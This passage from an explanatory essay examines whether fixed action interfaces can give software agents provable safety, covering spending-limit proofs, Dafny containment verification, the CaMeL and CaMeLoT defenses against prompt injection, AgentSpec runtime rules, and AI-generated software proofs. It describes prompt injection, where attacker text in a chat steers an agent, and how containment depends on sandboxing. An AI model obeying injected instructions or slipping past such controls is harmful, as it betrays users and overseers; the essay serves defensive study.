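Delgrange's paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. The verifier would check the program, so the result would apply to the warehouse only if the estimated error were right. Delgrange acknowledges that current estimates are conservative and often assume a fixed distribution of data or a fully explored environment. Neither assumption holds for a robot that keeps learning in a changing warehouse.

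## Does a fixed action interface do for software agents what physics does for machines?

A software agent that pays bills and answers email has no equations of motion. A language model chooses its actions, and nobody can derive the model's next output from scientific laws. But that output is only text until other software, called an agentic framework, turns it into calls to tools, such as "pay", "read file" or "send message". Engineers can give each call a type, which fixes the information it must contain, and a rule for when to carry it out. Because the framework is ordinary code, they can prove properties of it.

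The language model then corresponds to the unconstrained network in a hybrid model, and the framework to the known equations. In the bioreactor, the mass balance limited the biomass for any growth rate the network could supply. Similarly, an action interface is meant to limit what an agent does, whatever text the model produces.

### A spending limit that holds for any model

Suppose an agent may spend at most $100 a day. The framework keeps a running total s, which starts each day at zero. When the model requests a payment of a dollars, with a ≥ 0, the framework checks whether s + a ≤ 100. If so, it makes the payment and adds a to s. Otherwise, it refuses the request. If the model requests $60, $30, $20 and $10, the framework makes the first two payments, refuses the $20 because the total would reach $110, and makes the last one.

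The total starts below the limit. A refusal leaves it unchanged, and a payment raises it to s + a only after the framework has checked that s + a is within the limit. This proves that the total never exceeds $100, no matter how many requests the model makes or in what order.

The proof uses no facts about the model, so it still holds if someone retrains the model or replaces it with a more capable one. This is a guarantee by construction, like the cap on a residual policy. The proof is simpler than the one for the cap because the framework's response to each request is known exactly, whereas the cap's proof had to allow for an unknown force δ on the plant.

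### Proving it for a whole framework

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) apply this reasoning to a complete agentic framework. They use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and represent the language model as a procedure with no body that returns an action. The procedure specifies only the action's type, so Dafny has to prove that the rules hold for every action of that type.

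A real framework is more complicated than its rules, so the proof has two parts. The first proves that a simple abstract machine obeys the rules for every sequence of actions. The second proves that each step of a detailed model of the framework matches a step of the abstract machine.

In the spending example, the abstract machine would store only the total s, while a real program might store a list of payments. The two match as long as the list adds up to s. Adding $30 to a list that totals $60 matches a rise in s from 60 to 90, and refusing a payment matches a step that leaves s unchanged. If every step matches, every run of the program corresponds to a run of the abstract machine, which the first part has proved safe.

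Moon and Varshney tested the method on PocketFlow, a very small framework, with an interface of four kinds of action. They proved three rules:

- The agent reads files only inside a chosen folder.
- It calls only tools on an approved list.
- It stops after a set number of steps.

Language models wrote the specifications and proofs for two example agents, one that reads files and one that looks up documents to answer questions. Dafny checked each path through the agents' programs in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds, then translated the verified code into Python. When tested on a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, the Python code recorded only the permitted ones. The researchers did not measure how many useful tasks an agent can complete under these rules.

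The guarantee holds only if every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the interface, a condition Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. Their theorem assumes this condition, so engineers must ensure it by other means, such as a sandbox that isolates the agent's program from the rest of the computer. The proof also does not cover timing, hardware or programs that run at the same time, and it assumes that Dafny's checker and compiler are correct.

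The strength of the guarantee also depends on how narrow the interface is. If one of the permitted actions is to run any command on the computer, a proof that the agent takes only permitted actions rules out very little. PocketFlow is an easy case because it has only four kinds of action. Moon and Varshney name frameworks with dozens of kinds as the next test.

### What the interface cannot express

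The framework can check the rule "never send more than $100 a day" using the payment amounts, but it can't check "never send money to a fraudster" because an account number and an amount don't reveal what the recipient intends. Engineers can prove that the agent pays only accounts on an approved list. To conclude that it never pays a fraudster, they also have to assume that no fraudsters are on the list, which is a claim about people that analyzing the code can't establish.

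| Rule | What the framework needs to know | Provable at the interface? |
|---|---|---|
| Spend at most $100 a day | Payments already made | Yes |
| Pay only approved accounts | The list | Yes |
| Pay only a recipient named by the user | Where the account number came from | Yes, if the framework tracks this |
| Never pay a fraudster | The recipient's intentions | No |
| Never send a false statement | Whether the statement is true | No |

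The last row is an example of what Moon and Varshney call a content-level property. They say their method cannot cover truthfulness, deception or manipulation, because these depend on what the model's words mean.

A rule that can be proved to hold can still limit the damage when a rule that can't be proved fails. If a network screens recipients for fraud and misses some, the $100 daily spending limit caps the loss at $3,000 over 30 days, however bad the screening is. Lowering the limit would strengthen that guarantee but make the agent less useful.

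### Separating instructions from data

Proving the third rule in the table requires a framework that records where each piece of information came from. Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere built such a framework, CaMeL, in 2025 to defend agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that an agent reads. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works and extends it.

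CaMeL uses two language models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The second extracts information from untrusted text, such as emails, but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the plan and labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against written rules and allows or refuses the call.

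Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in a group chat and send him the time of a meeting. The plan has three steps: read the chat, extract the address with the second model, and send the message. Nothing in the chat can add a fourth step, because the model that wrote the plan never receives the chat as input. A malicious message could still affect which address the second model returns, so the interpreter labels the address as untrusted, and a rule can block anything from being sent to it.

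That rule also blocks the task when there is no attack, because Bob's real address comes from the same chat. To measure how often this kind of thing happens, Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL without attacks on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that covers office work, banking, travel and chat. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the plans. CaMeL completed 49 tasks. Another 22 failed because the plan did not do what the user wanted, and a stronger model would probably reduce these failures. Most of the remaining 26 failed because CaMeL's rules blocked them. The experiment did not include an undefended agent, so it does not show exactly how many more tasks the agent would have completed without the defence.

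CaMeL checks each call as the plan runs, while its extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before it starts. CaMeLoT converts the plan into a finite set of states and uses a model checker, a program that examines every path through them. It can therefore check rules about order, such as "every incident ticket the agent opens must later be resolved or escalated". In a test with seven unsafe plans for a computer security team, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues expected this gap because they had chosen rules that CaMeL cannot naturally express.

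CaMeLoT can reject a safe plan because it assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times, just as a verifier can reject a safe controller when the computed reachable set is larger than the real one. The same assumption keeps it from missing a violation that the loop could cause. In the benchmark, it could fully check only 22 of CaMeL's 28 rules for tool calls in advance. Most of the others depend on facts known only when the plan runs, such as who can open a shared file. It completed 51 of the 97 tasks, about as many as CaMeL.

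Neither system has a proof that its own code is correct. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the interpreter is based on Python, whose flexible features prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. It suggests a purpose-built language instead. The analogy with physics holds only if the interface behaves in an exactly defined way, which engineers have to design for from the start.

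### Enforcing written rules while the agent runs

Rules can also be added to an existing agent without separating its models. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, before any transfer, if the recipient is not a verified family member, the software asks the user to confirm. Other responses stop the agent, take a preset action or make the language model reconsider.

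The rules took only milliseconds to check. In tests, they stopped more than 90% of unsafe program runs by a coding agent. A second agent, which controlled a robot arm, carried out between 15% and 79% of the hazardous instructions in nine of ten categories without the rules, and none with them. Its success rate on safe tasks fell modestly, from 58.6% to 54.3%.

However, the researchers wrote these rules from the benchmarks' own descriptions of the risks, so the results show that rules can stop hazards that somebody has already described. OpenAI's o1 model also wrote rules. Given a small sample of the coding agent's cases, it wrote rules that stopped 87% of the risky code in the remaining cases. Its driving rules, written without sample cases, prevented traffic violations in five of eight scenarios.

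The conditions can also rely on a good deal of unstated judgement. One rule stops the robot from pouring water unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. The software can enforce this list exactly, but a person has to get the list right, and the robot has to recognise the houseplant.

### Where the analogy with physics fails

A reactor conserves mass whether or not anyone has written a balance equation for it, but the $100 limit exists only because somebody chose it and software enforces it. The owner can raise the limit, and it does not apply to payments made outside the framework. A physical law needs no equivalent of effect exclusivity because it applies to every part of the reactor.

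This difference partly favours software. The bioreactor's yield was a measured value that could be wrong, and engineers could not make the cells match the model. With an agentic framework, engineers can generate the running program from the verified one, which leaves a much smaller gap between the two to measure. They can also tighten a rule that proves too weak.

The second difference is harder to fix. A physical law correctly describes what will happen, so it helps with prediction. In the Swiss apartment, the models that kept the physics of heating intact were also slightly more accurate than the plain network. An interface rule separates permitted actions from forbidden ones but contains no information about what a permitted action leads to. Suppose the agent pays a $40 electricity bill. The framework can prove that the payment is within the limit, but it can't determine whether the user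 had already paid the bill or needed the money for rent, because those facts are outside the interface.

The same applies to rules about order. CaMeLoT can prove that a plan always reaches the call that marks an incident as resolved, but not that the intruder has left the network. A spending limit also does not ensure that the agent does anything useful, because a framework that refuses every payment satisfies it.

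To prove more, engineers would need a model of the agent's environment, which the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal also requires. Delgrange discusses a strict way to use such models, called safe policy improvement. It keeps every model that fits the data and accepts a change in the agent's behaviour only if the change is an improvement under all of them. Noise-bounded identification similarly kept every coefficient that fitted the one-line plant. However, safe policy improvement needs a lot of data and so far does not scale beyond small problems whose states can be listed in a table.

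### Proofs are getting cheaper, but choosing what to prove is not

Frameworks and interpreters are software, and AI has greatly reduced the work of proving properties of software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries that its model Claude produced in collaboration with the company Theorem. Such work used to take experts years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the project took a few weeks.

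The proofs cover 239 test programs built from the libraries. For any input smaller than 64 MB, each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, reports about 180 million lines of proof in total. A typical program has 18,000 machine instructions and a proof of 600,000 lines, or about 33 lines per instruction.

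Nobody has to read those lines. Kleppmann (2025) argued a year earlier in *Prediction* that AI suits this work because a small proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so it does not matter if the model makes things up. An action interface has the same structure, in which a small trusted program checks the output of an untrusted model.

Because the proofs concern compiled programs, people also have to take less on trust. Moon and Varshney, for example, rely on Dafny's compiler, while a proof about the compiled program doesn't require trusting the compiler. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) presents a machine-checked proof that covers a complete Linux program on the x86 processors found in most PCs and servers. Experts guided the AI models in that project. Keles (2026) notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that such proofs still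 depend on models of the processor and of Linux.

Choosing the property to prove was unusually easy in Anthropic's project, because "it does not crash" is a sensible requirement for almost any program and the libraries' existing tests showed which functions to check. But the property is modest, since a compression library that returned an empty file for every input would satisfy it. Claude also proved a much stronger result, that the zlib compression code in Linux follows its published standard. That proof was possible because people had already written the standard, and no such document exists for a task like handling someone's email sensibly.

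Language models can also write specifications, but less reliably than proofs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) collect the evidence in *The proof is in the spec*. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have a commercial interest, but most of their figures come from other groups' studies. In one, leading models wrote specifications of existing systems that were almost always grammatically correct but matched the code only about 46% of the time. In another, 89.5% of an agent's formal statements of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning.

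One of their examples shows how a proof can be valid but useless. A model had to formalise the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45). The model declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the claim never applies, and a proof checker accepts it as true.

Moon and Varshney found the same kind of failure in their own work. Their document agent was supposed to open only approved documents, but the template for its specification had a list for tool calls and none for documents. In one version of the experiment, the language model that wrote the specification was given the agent's code and left the list empty. The rule "every tool call on the list is approved" was then true because there were no calls to check. The specification passed all three of the researchers' quality tests and Dafny accepted the proof, although nothing in the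 specification restricted which documents the agent opened. When the model was not given the code, it used the list to represent documents, and the rule then restricted the agent to approved documents.

Keles recommends that people stop calling software "formally verified" and state which properties they have verified. He adds that correctness is harder to define in the parts of a system closest to its users. An agent that acts on a person's behalf is one of those parts. Even a limit of $100 a day is ambiguous. If "a day" means a calendar day, the framework can reset the total at midnight. If it means any 24-hour period, the framework has to record the time of each payment. Only the owner of the money can say which one they meant, although a proof checker can handle either.
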